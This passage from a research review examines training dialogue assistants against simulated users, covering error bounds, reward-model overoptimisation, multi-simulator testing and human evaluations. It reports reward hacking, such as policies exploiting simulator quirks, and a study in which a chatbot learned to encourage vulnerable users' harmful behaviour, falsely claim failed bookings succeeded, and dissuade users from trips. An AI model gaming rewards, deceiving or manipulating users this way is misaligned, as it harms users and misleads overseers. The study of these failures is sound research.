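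Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, provide further evidence that model size isn't the main obstacle. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a judge's scores and written criticism, and it beat GPT-5.4 on two tests of user simulation (0.71 to 0.54 and 0.93 to 0.58). On a test of imitating students' mistakes in mathematics, however, it scored 0.56 to GPT-5.4's 0.57, so learning to simulate users apparently doesn't teach a model to reproduce students' faulty reasoning.

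### Low scores, but better training partners

The evidence on fine-tuned simulators conflicts. The four that Zhou and colleagues tested had USI scores between 46.9 and 67.2, lower than those of many ordinary prompted models. UserLM sometimes dropped the user role and introduced itself as a customer service agent. Yet Suh and colleagues trained a better assistant against a fine-tuned simulator than against a role-playing one, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also reports the best results with learned simulators.

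Differences between the tasks explain part of this. UserLM learned from open-ended chats in which it received only a general goal, whereas a τ-bench customer has to follow a paragraph of exact instructions about orders, names and payment methods. The fine-tuned simulators that did well, including DIAL and the simulated students on Eedi, mostly learned from the kind of conversation they were tested on. Suh and colleagues likewise trained their simulator on general chats and used it to train a general assistant.

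The index may also give too little weight to what matters for training. UserLM scored lowest on style and information, partly because it put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details into each message as people did. It scored 80.0 on reactions, higher than GPT-4o. That measure is crude, but it is the only one of the six that concerns how a customer responds when things go wrong. Nobody has trained assistants against all 31 simulators and tested them with people, so it is not known whether simulators with a higher USI are better to train against. Until someone does, a developer would do better to fine-tune a simulator on conversations from the intended setting, then check whether it ranks several existing assistants in the same order as real users do.

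## What happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect simulator

A simulator that ranks existing assistants correctly can still be unsuitable for training a new one. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high reward with the simulator, and so produces an assistant that did not exist when the developer checked the simulator. Some of that behaviour also helps real people, but the rest earns reward only because of the simulator's errors.

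### How errors build up over a conversation

One unrealistic reply from a simulated user can change the rest of the conversation. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far such errors can separate a policy's average total reward with a simulator, $J_{\text{sim}}$, from its average with real users, $J_{\text{real}}$. Suppose a conversation has $H$ turns, numbered from 0. In each turn, the policy writes a message, the user replies, and the policy receives a reward between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$.

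The simulator's error at turn $t$, $\delta_t$, measures how much its probabilities of giving each possible reply differ from a real user's. It is the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities, averaged over the conversations that the policy has with real users. The error is 0 for a perfect simulator and 2 for one that only gives replies no real user would give. A simulator that behaved exactly like a real user except for one impossible reply in every 40 would have an error of only 0.05.

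Now let $E_t$ be the same kind of difference, but between whole transcripts at the start of turn $t$. Conversations with real and simulated users start the same way, so $E_0 = 0$. The policy adds nothing to the difference, because it responds to the same transcript in the same way whoever is on the other side. The user's reply adds at most $\delta_t$, so

$$E_{t+1} \le E_t + \delta_t$$

By the end of turn $t$, the difference is therefore at most $\delta_0 + \dots + \delta_t$, and the average reward for that turn can differ by at most $R_{\max}$ times this sum. Adding up the rewards for all the turns counts $\delta_0$ a total of $H$ times, $\delta_1$ a total of $H-1$ times, and so on:

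$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

If the error is 0.05 at every turn, the bound for a 5-turn conversation is 0.05 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) $R_{\max}$, or 0.75 $R_{\max}$. For 10 turns, it is 2.75 $R_{\max}$. Doubling the length almost quadruples the bound because an early error can affect every later reward. The highest possible total reward only doubles, from 5 to 10 $R_{\max}$, so the bound rises from 15% to 27.5% of that total.

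Wang and colleagues emphasise this quadratic growth, but their own experiments give a single reward at the end, as most tutoring experiments do. Only the final transcript then matters, each error counts once, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of turns:

$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \delta_i$$

With the same error of 0.05, this gives a bound of 0.25 $R_{\max}$ for 5 turns and 0.5 $R_{\max}$ for 10. For a solve rate, which can't be negative, the bound is half as large, or 0.125 for 5 turns and 0.25 for 10. A simulated solve rate of 0.60 after a 10-turn lesson is therefore compatible with a real one anywhere between 0.35 and 0.85. When the simulated student also takes the post-test, the test effectively adds one more turn in which the simulator can be wrong.

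The bound describes the worst case, since errors can cancel out and many differences in wording don't affect the result. But $\delta$ is also much larger than 0.05 for current simulators. In the τ-bench comparison by Zhou and colleagues, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. If the preceding conversations were alike, that difference alone would put $\delta$ at 0.56 or more. The bound for a solve rate after 10 turns would then be at least 2.8, which is uninformative because a solve rate can't exceed 1.

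Simulated conversations may also become less like human ones with each turn. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment with human and simulated users, concludes this from two differences between them. The models were more sycophantic than the human users but less sycophantic than the simulated ones, and the two kinds of user influenced the models in different ways.

### Why even a small bound offers little reassurance

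A developer who finds that $\delta$ is small before training can't assume it will stay small, because $\delta$ is an average over the conversations that a particular policy has with real users, and training changes the policy.

Suppose a simulated student behaves exactly like a real one except after the phrase "It's easy now, isn't it?", which instantly clears up its confusion. No real student reacts that way, so the error after this phrase is 2. The untrained tutor uses the phrase in 1% of its messages, so the average error is 0.02. For a five-turn lesson with solve rate as the reward, the bound is only 0.05.

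Conversations that contain the phrase score above their group's average, so GRPO makes the phrase more likely in the next batch, which gives training more examples to reinforce. If the tutor ends up using it in 60% of its messages, the average error is 1.2 and the bound is 3. The simulator has not changed, but it is now wrong about most of the messages the tutor sends.

A developer who picks the highest-scoring of several policies will tend to pick one that the simulator overrates, even if the simulator has no overall bias. Suppose ten tutors all have a true solve rate of 0.5, and the simulator's errors in rating them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top tutor will score about 0.65 on average, despite being no better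 than the others. With 100 equally good tutors, the top score would average about 0.75.

This error comes from how the simulator reacts to each tutor's style. Running more simulated lessons doesn't remove it, because the simulator keeps reacting in the same way.

Selection does help when the tutors really differ. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where true quality $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and both follow bell curves. The share of an apparent advantage that is real is

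$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the ten tutors' true solve rates also have a standard deviation of 0.1, the share is one half, so the winner will appear about 0.22 better than average but actually be about 0.11 better. Errors of this kind make the improvement smaller than it looks, but a higher score still means a better tutor on average. Further training can make the policy worse only if the score becomes less accurate in the conversations that training favours, as it does with the stock phrase.

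### Reward models fail in the same way

Researchers first measured this decline carefully in reward models. Measuring it requires many true ratings, and human ratings would have been too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses, then optimised policies against the smaller models.

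At first both scores rose. The smaller model's score then kept rising while the gold score levelled off and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gold score falls back to where it began at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$ times, or about 2.7 times, as far from the starting model. By then the policy is no better than before training, although the reward model gives it a much higher score.

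Best-of-$n$ sampling, a simpler method, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Its gold score followed a similar curve, $d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$, which returns to its starting level at twice the distance at which it peaks. The decline therefore also occurs without reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues attribute the falling part of the curve mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more. The gold standard was a model, so the experiment leaves out the mistakes people make when judging responses.

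DPO has the same problem even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's choices serve as the true standard. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Collecting more preference data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, compare training to choosing among random draws on the basis of noisy comparisons, much like choosing among the ten tutors. They prove that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

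$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 41%. The formula also suggests how much drift to allow, since $K$ above about $\log M$ adds risk without adding any improvement that the data can support. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied, fitted the formula closely. Simulators may not follow the same law, but it is a reason to doubt that a few thousand extra transcripts would make one safe to optimise against indefinitely.

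The clearest recent example from dialogue is a counselling model that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained with a reward model learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The counselling model's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the score it got from the reward model kept rising. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. A psychologist comparing two single replies has no reason to object to that word, even though a patient who hears it in most replies might.

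Baldo and colleagues then trained on conversations instead of single replies, with a language model playing the patient. The reward model was given the counsellor's earlier replies, so it could in principle have penalised the repetition. The score on the MindEval benchmark still rose and then fell, and the policy relied on some of the same habits, including asking one question after another. A language model scores MindEval, so the decline is measured by a second model's ratings rather than by patients' recovery.

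### What policies have learned from flawed simulators

The tutor that learned to give away answers was exploiting the post-test, since a real student could also have copied the answers. Other failures depend on the simulated user.

Sometimes a flaw in the simulator just leaves a gap in what the policy learns. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, describe a language model that plays a beginner in linear algebra but understands every explanation immediately. A tutor trained with it gains nothing by finding a better explanation, because every explanation works. Similarly, a simulated patient who volunteers every symptom gives a medical assistant no practice in asking good questions, and a simulated shopper who accepts the first reasonable coffee machine doesn't teach a sales assistant to find out what the customer wants.

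Other simulator flaws lead the policy to learn the wrong behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to help users revise documents and solve mathematics problems. They trained one version on fixed logs of earlier conversations, one with a role-playing simulator, and one with a simulator calibrated by fine-tuning on recorded conversations. The editing score is BLEU, which measures how much wording the final document shares with a reference version. The mathematics score is the percentage of problems for which the assistant's own final answer was correct.

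| Training | Editing score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3 ± 0.6 |
| Fixed logs | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0 ± 0.0 |
| Uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3 ± 3.4 |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5 ± 1.3 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across three runs. Compared with fixed logs, the uncalibrated simulator improved mathematics by 4.3 points but worsened editing by 7.7, leaving the assistant worse at editing than before training. A likely reason for the difference is that an assistant can often solve a mathematics problem with little help from the user, but can't revise a document well without finding out what the user wants.

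Wang and colleagues blame the simulator's sycophancy, which led it to accept poor edits and reveal parts of the correct answer too early. The simulator's acceptance did not directly raise the assistant's reward, which was the BLEU score, so the leaks may matter more. The simulator's prompt contained the reference document, so an assistant could have learned to rely on the simulator telling it what to write, then done badly with users who revealed less.

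Calibration clearly reversed the drop in editing performance, but its other benefits are less certain. The 2.2-point gain in mathematics over the uncalibrated simulator and the 0.8-point gain in editing over fixed logs are both within the variation between runs.

The calibration conversations came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user, although the paper describes calibration as learning from human behaviour. The same model played the user in the final evaluation, so calibration made the simulated user in training more like the one in the evaluation. The results show that a mismatch between the two can do serious harm. They don't show how closely the calibrated simulator resembles people, or whether people would prefer the resulting assistant.

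Rewarding a verified outcome doesn't prevent this kind of over-optimisation. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes training customer-service agents with rewards based on the state of a database, while DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. The simulator's temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's wording varies, was low in one version and high in another.

The agent trained with predictable simulated customers earned higher training rewards, and earned them sooner, than the agent trained with more varied ones. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, the first agent's score on shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while the second agent's score held up and eventually overtook it. The first agent's score didn't fall when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer.

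The program that checked the database worked correctly throughout. *LOGIGEN* suggests that the agent had learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores are consistent with that explanation but don't identify the phrasings. They also show that a developer relying on the training reward alone would have chosen the worse agent.

### Learning whom to manipulate

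A policy rewarded for user approval can also learn to treat users differently from one another. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings. In one, users asked a chatbot for support with problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Some users approved of replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot could read each user's background, which contained clues about which kind of user they were.

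When only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This strategy maximised its reward, because the chatbot could tell the two groups apart and so could encourage the vulnerable users without losing reward from the others.

Errors on such a small group barely affect the average. If a simulator were perfect for 98% of users and completely wrong for the other 2%, its average error $\delta$ would be only 0.04. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language also missed the behaviour. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's.

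In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about the booking but began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that training models to be truthful can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect.

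Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data also worked poorly. Even when they made up three-quarters of the data, the chatbot in the support setting remained harmful. Its benchmark scores improved, however, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was solved.

Williams and colleagues deliberately created simulated users whose approval could be won by harmful means, and no real people took part, so the experiment can't show how common such users are or how they would react. It does show that ordinary training can lead a policy to find a small group of them without being told to look. A more faithful simulator wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If 2% of real users reward harmful encouragement, an accurate simulator will include them, and the problem is using their approval as the reward.

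### Limiting drift and stopping early

The usual defence is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the starting model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

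The penalty also can't distinguish a bad habit from a good one. Raising the stock phrase from 1% to 60% of the tutor's messages requires a KL divergence per message of at least

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.01} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.99} \approx 2.1$$

That is about as much drift as writing 21 versions of each message and always sending the highest-scoring one. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty for five messages would be about 1.05, more than the reward for a perfect solve rate, so the tutor would have to use the phrase less. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty would be about 0.1, and the phrase could easily add more reward than that. But a useful habit that was equally rare at the start, such as asking students to explain their reasoning, would incur exactly the same penalty. A penalty strong enough to block every exploit would also block much of what the developer wants the tutor to learn.

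Stopping early takes no extra resources, provided the developer knows when to stop. The developer can't use the training reward to decide this, because it keeps rising even as the policy gets worse. In the *LOGIGEN* experiment the decline was visible only with a different simulator, and in the counselling experiment only on a separate benchmark. The developer therefore needs a measure that isn't used in training. Using that measure to choose among many saved versions of the policy brings back the selection effect, so the chosen version then needs a fresh test.

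Some problems also appear too soon for early stopping to help. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviours emerge within a few rounds of training, so there was no long period of safe improvement to preserve.

### Testing and training with several simulators

Education researchers raised the problem of unreliable simulators well before language models could simulate students. Their simulators were statistical models that estimated what a student knew and predicted the next answer. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, warned that such simulations can overestimate how well new teaching methods work. A policy derived from one student model looks best when it is tested on that same model, because the test repeats the assumptions that produced the policy.

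They proposed testing each teaching policy on several student models. With invented solve rates, the result might look like this:

| | Student model A | Student model B | Student model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor trained with A | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Tutor trained with B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Current tutor | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The tutor trained with A has the highest single score, but it does worse than the current tutor with the other two student models. The tutor trained with B beats the current one with all three, so it is a better candidate for a trial with students. Doroudi and colleagues applied the method to a fractions tutor and a concept-learning task, and describe how it could detect which policies may fail with real students and which may succeed.

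Training can also use the average reward from several simulators. If four simulators' scores for a tutor each have an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors are unrelated, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest-scoring of ten equally good tutors is then overrated by about 0.08 instead of 0.15. But language models learn from similar text and receive similar training as assistants, so their errors are probably related. If the correlation between any two simulators' errors is 0.5, the highest-scoring tutor is still overrated by about 0.12 with four simulators, and adding more cannot reduce this below about 0.11.

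The variety of simulators therefore matters more than their number. Four assistants that all understand every explanation are little better than one, even if they have different names and hobbies. A learned simulator, a role-playing simulator and a statistical student model would be more likely to have different faults. The high-temperature simulator in the *LOGIGEN* experiment helped even though only its wording varied, and *LOGIGEN* recommends also using different underlying models and simulating users who interrupt or make mistakes.

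A stricter option is to reward the policy by its lowest score across the simulators. A tutor must then do well with every simulated student to earn a high reward, so a flaw in one simulator is hard to exploit. But if one simulator always produces a confused student after a good explanation, the tutor may not learn to give that explanation.

### Updating the simulator as the policy changes

The most direct way to correct the simulator's growing error is to pause after some training, let real users talk to the current policy, and fine-tune the simulator on those conversations before continuing. If the tutor has started to overuse a stock phrase, the new conversations will include students who remain confused after hearing it.

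Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much such updates would help with reward models. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Four stages would add about 1.4 $\beta d$, and doubling that gain would take sixteen stages. The prediction assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. It also covers only the loss from moving towards outputs unlike the reward model's training data, so noise would still inflate the winner's score at each stage.

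Baldo and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They turned examples of the habits that their counselling policy had learned to exploit into about 15,000 new preference pairs, added these to the roughly 30,000 in the original training set, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. The benchmark score again rose and fell, and the new policy's bad habits were mostly different from the old ones. The reward model's accuracy on its own test barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so that test was not a useful guide to how easily a policy could exploit the model.

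This is strong evidence against assuming that fixing a list of known faults once solves the problem. It is weaker evidence against repeated updates with real users, because the new pairs contained no fresh human judgements. A language model identified the bad habits, and the old reward model helped choose the good examples.

Baldo and colleagues had more success by correcting the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model checked 32 of the policy's latest replies for suspicious habits that the reward model favoured. It could then add a penalty, which a judge model applied to all later replies. The final MindEval score was 3.80 with the penalties and 3.37 without them. Early stopping alone could not have matched this, because the run without penalties peaked at 3.69, compared with 3.92 for the run with them. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark, but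 scores from a different judge, Kimi K3, showed a similar advantage.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a model that learned to get high scores from a small judge model through very long replies, needless questions and repetition. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these behaviours but led to others that also exploited the judge. A stronger judge was harder to exploit but too expensive to use for training.

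Such penalties also depend on a model recognising the fault in a transcript. This is easy when most replies begin with "Okay", but much harder when a simulated student recovers from its confusion too quickly. In that case the tutor's explanation and the student's answer both look sensible, and only real students can show that the explanation doesn't work.

A few dozen real lessons should be enough for a developer to notice a common fault, such as a tutor using a misleading phrase in most of its messages. Rare groups of users are harder to protect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a developer needs about 150 conversations with different users for a 95% chance of including even one vulnerable user, and one conversation is rarely enough to reveal a pattern.

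## Whether gains made in simulation carry over to people

Few researchers who train a dialogue system on simulated users then test it with real ones. Among those who have, some found a clear benefit and others found none, partly because they trained and tested their systems differently.

### Changing only the simulator

Suh and colleagues ran the most controlled of these experiments. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, with GRPO and changed only the simulated user. The rubric, training settings and two judge models that supplied the reward stayed the same. Each copy was trained on roughly 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five exchanges.

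All the main simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest role-playing simulator received a goal and an instruction to act like a human user. A second version opened each conversation with a real user's first message, and a third received a personality trait, such as impatience. Suh and colleagues built the learned simulator by fine-tuning the model on the user messages in about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

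They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns, chose the better reply each time and continued the conversation from it. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants.

| Assistant | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simplest role-playing simulator | Untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
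| Trained with the learned simulator | Untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the learned simulator | Trained with the simplest role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator made no difference that people could detect. The same amount of training with the learned simulator produced a modest improvement: the resulting assistant won about 58% of comparisons with the untrained one, counting a tie as half a win. Participants often described the assistant trained with the learned simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found its replies too long. They called the one trained with the role-playing simulator thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

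Each simulator was used to train only one assistant of this size, so the intervals reflect differences among participants but not variation between training runs.

Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users. Three judge models not used in training checked each response against a list of about 11 criteria. This test covered more simulators than the test with people.

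| Simulator used in training | Criteria met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | |
| Role-playing, simplest version | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, personality | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Role-playing, personality, newer 14B model | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Role-playing, personality, newer 32B model | 59.2% | 63.3% |
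| Learned, 7B model | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Learned, 14B model | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Learned, 32B model | 64.8% | 75.0% |

Training with a larger learned simulator produced a better assistant, but training with a larger role-playing simulator did not reliably do so. Almost all of the benefit from enlarging the learned simulator came from the step to 32 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a user, whereas fine-tuning a larger model captures more of how real users write. Larger learned simulators also predicted unseen user messages more accurately.

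A difference in how training conversations began complicates the human test. With the learned simulator, each conversation began with a real user's message, while the simplest role-playing simulator invented its own. In the table's WildBench results, giving the role-playing simulator a real opening message raised the share of criteria met by 3.0 points, compared with a gap of 7.9 points between the simplest version and the learned simulator. People never compared the assistants trained with the better role-playing simulators, so the 50.6% result may understate how well role-playing simulators work in general.

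The choice of writing tasks may also have favoured the learned simulator. Its advantage on WildBench was largest (12.9 points) in creative writing, where the assistant has to find out what the user wants. There was no reliable difference in mathematics or coding.

Judge models supplied the reward in every condition, so the experiment isolates the simulator's effect under only one kind of reward. The effect might be larger or smaller if a program checked the result instead. The human test measured which replies people preferred, but not whether they ended up with better writing.

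### Testing an assistant with unfamiliar simulators

Human tests are expensive, so Suh and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. In cross-simulator evaluation, an assistant trained with one simulator talks to the others. These are the judges' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained | Trained with simplest role-playing | Trained with role-playing, real opening | Trained with role-playing, personality | Trained with learned simulator |
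|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, simplest version | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-playing, personality | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because a cooperative simulator raises every assistant's score. In the first row, which shows tests with the simplest role-playing simulator, the assistant trained with that simulator scores 88.5 and the one trained with the learned simulator scores 88.7. A developer who ran only this test would see no reason to prefer either. In tests with the learned simulator, the assistant trained with it leads by 9.6 points, and people also preferred that assistant.

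The last row addresses the objection that the learned simulator merely favours the model trained with it. Suh and colleagues built the second learned simulator from later conversations with different ChatGPT models and used it only for testing, and the ranking stayed the same.

Cross-simulator evaluation identified the assistant that people preferred, but it still overstated the benefit of training with a role-playing simulator. When evaluated with the simplest role-playing simulator, the assistant trained with that simulator beat the untrained assistant by 20.0 points. With the learned simulator, the lead fell to 12.0 points, which is still large for two assistants that people found equally good. Much of the remaining lead may come from the judges, because the models that produced these scores had also supplied the training reward. An assistant that had learned to produce what they score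 highly would do well with any of the simulators. On WildBench, which used different judges, the same assistant won only 55.4% of comparisons.

The measured gain also depends on conversation length. When the learned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with it had a lead over the assistant trained with real opening messages, and that lead grew as conversations continued. When the role-playing simulator played the user, the lead stayed roughly constant. A test of one or two exchanges could therefore miss most of the difference.

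### A role-playing simulator that did produce gains

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B as an assistant, with GPT-4o mini playing the user, and found that people rated the trained assistant higher than the original. The simulator's prompt included the instruction "Provide vague or incomplete demands in the early stages of the conversation", so that the assistant would need to ask what the user wanted.

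The reward for a reply $m_j$ depends on where the conversation goes next:

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{conversation so far},\ m_j,\ \text{later turns})\big]$$

To estimate this average, the training program continues the conversation three times, for up to two more turns, and scores each continuation. The score $R$ adds a measure of success on the task to a judge model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, then subtracts a penalty for length. The measure of success is similarity to a reference document for writing and test results for code.

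In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes one that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks about the user's preferences. A judge that rates only the immediate reply prefers the finished code, but the forward-looking reward is higher for the question because asking it leads to a correct function.

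In a human test by Wu and colleagues, 201 people each wrote a document over at least eight exchanges with the untrained model, the same model prompted to be proactive, or the trained model. Of those who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. They also finished 10.4% sooner. The prompted model did not achieve this, and its users took longer than those with the trained model. One of its users complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

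The published percentages are consistent with groups of 58 people for the trained model and 61 for the untrained one. If those were the group sizes, the 95% interval around the 17.6-point difference runs from roughly 0 to 35 points. The result is encouraging, but the true benefit could be very small.

Suh and colleagues followed the same general protocol for their human test and used a similar role-playing prompt, yet they found no benefit. Several other things differed:

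| | Wu and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assistant | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
| Role-playing simulator | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 14B |
| Reward | Task success, judged interactivity and brevity | Judges' ratings of quality |
| Examples from a stronger assistant | Conversations with GPT-4o as the assistant | None |
| Human judgement | Ratings of one assistant | Choice between two replies at every turn |

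People may have preferred the trained assistant because it had learned from a stronger model, GPT-4o. Before the smaller model practised with simulated users, it trained on conversations in which GPT-4o played the assistant. In the simulated writing test, this stage raised one version's score from 32.2 to 36.4, and practice with simulated users then raised it only to 36.8. The simulator contributed to that first stage too, though, because the forward-looking reward had selected the best of GPT-4o's replies.

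The reward probably mattered too. Wu and colleagues explicitly rewarded interactivity, and an assistant can learn to ask a question before writing even from an unrealistic simulated user, provided that user has information to give. This habit was useful in their human test because participants had made notes in advance and were told to "share them gradually", which made them behave more like the simulated users. A judge's general rating of quality doesn't specifically reward asking questions, so an assistant trained on it depends more on the simulated user's reactions to learn what works.

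The way people judged the replies could also hide some benefits. When a clarifying question appears beside a finished draft, the draft may look better even if the question would lead to a better final document. In the test by Suh and colleagues, people also continued from whichever reply they had chosen, so neither assistant controlled a whole conversation. The judging method can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same test detected a benefit from the learned simulator.

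Wu and colleagues show that a developer can train with a role-playing simulator and get an assistant that people rate higher. They did not train a version with a learned simulator, so their result doesn't show that role-playing works as well. Role-playing may be good enough to teach a specific habit that the reward already encourages, but not to find out what users want.

### Chess advice from a simulated player's mistakes

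*StudentSim* brings the question back to tutoring and proposes two measures of a simulated student. Behavioural fidelity ($\mathcal{F}$) is how closely the simulator's response to a problem matches the one the real student gave. Guidance responsiveness ($\mathcal{R}$) is how often the simulator corrects a wrong response after reading a tutor's advice. For chess, where each response is a single move, these are

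$$\mathcal{F} = \Pr\big[M(x) = m\big], \qquad \mathcal{R} = \Pr\big[M(x, m, \tau) = m^*\big]$$

Here $M$ is the simulator, $x$ is the position, $m$ is the move the player made, $\tau$ is the tutor's advice, and $m^*$ is the better move the advice points to. Both measures are averages over players. For English essays, fidelity compares the rate and types of errors, because no simulator would reproduce a whole essay.

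The researchers first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on many students' records in each subject, then adapted a copy to each individual student.

| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, trained simulator | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Mathematics | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

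Responsiveness, unlike fidelity, doesn't compare the simulator with a real person. A simulator that follows every piece of good advice would score a perfect 1, even if the real student would have stayed confused. In one chess position, a player pushed a pawn and missed a winning queen check. After the game, a language model acting as the tutor wrote advice for the experiment. It hinted at a check from one side of the board without naming a square, and the trained simulator found the best move. Nobody knows whether the player would have found it with the same hint.

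*StudentSim* correctly argues that a simulator must respond to advice to be useful for training, since a tutor can't learn from a student who never changes. But a student who learns too easily is a poor guide to which explanation is best, so a higher responsiveness score could mean either that the simulator is better or that it is too easily taught.

The researchers then trained their chess tutor by rewarding it when its advice led the simulated player to a better move. This version of the simulator represented players in general. Each training example started with a real player's bad move, and the chess engine Stockfish measured the improvement. They trained a second tutor the same way with GPT-5.4 as the player, while a third had no reinforcement learning. Competitive chess players then rated the advice.

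| Tutor | Advice without a misleading factual error | Quality of guidance (1 to 5) | Personalisation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the player | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained simulator as the player, plus two extra scores | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

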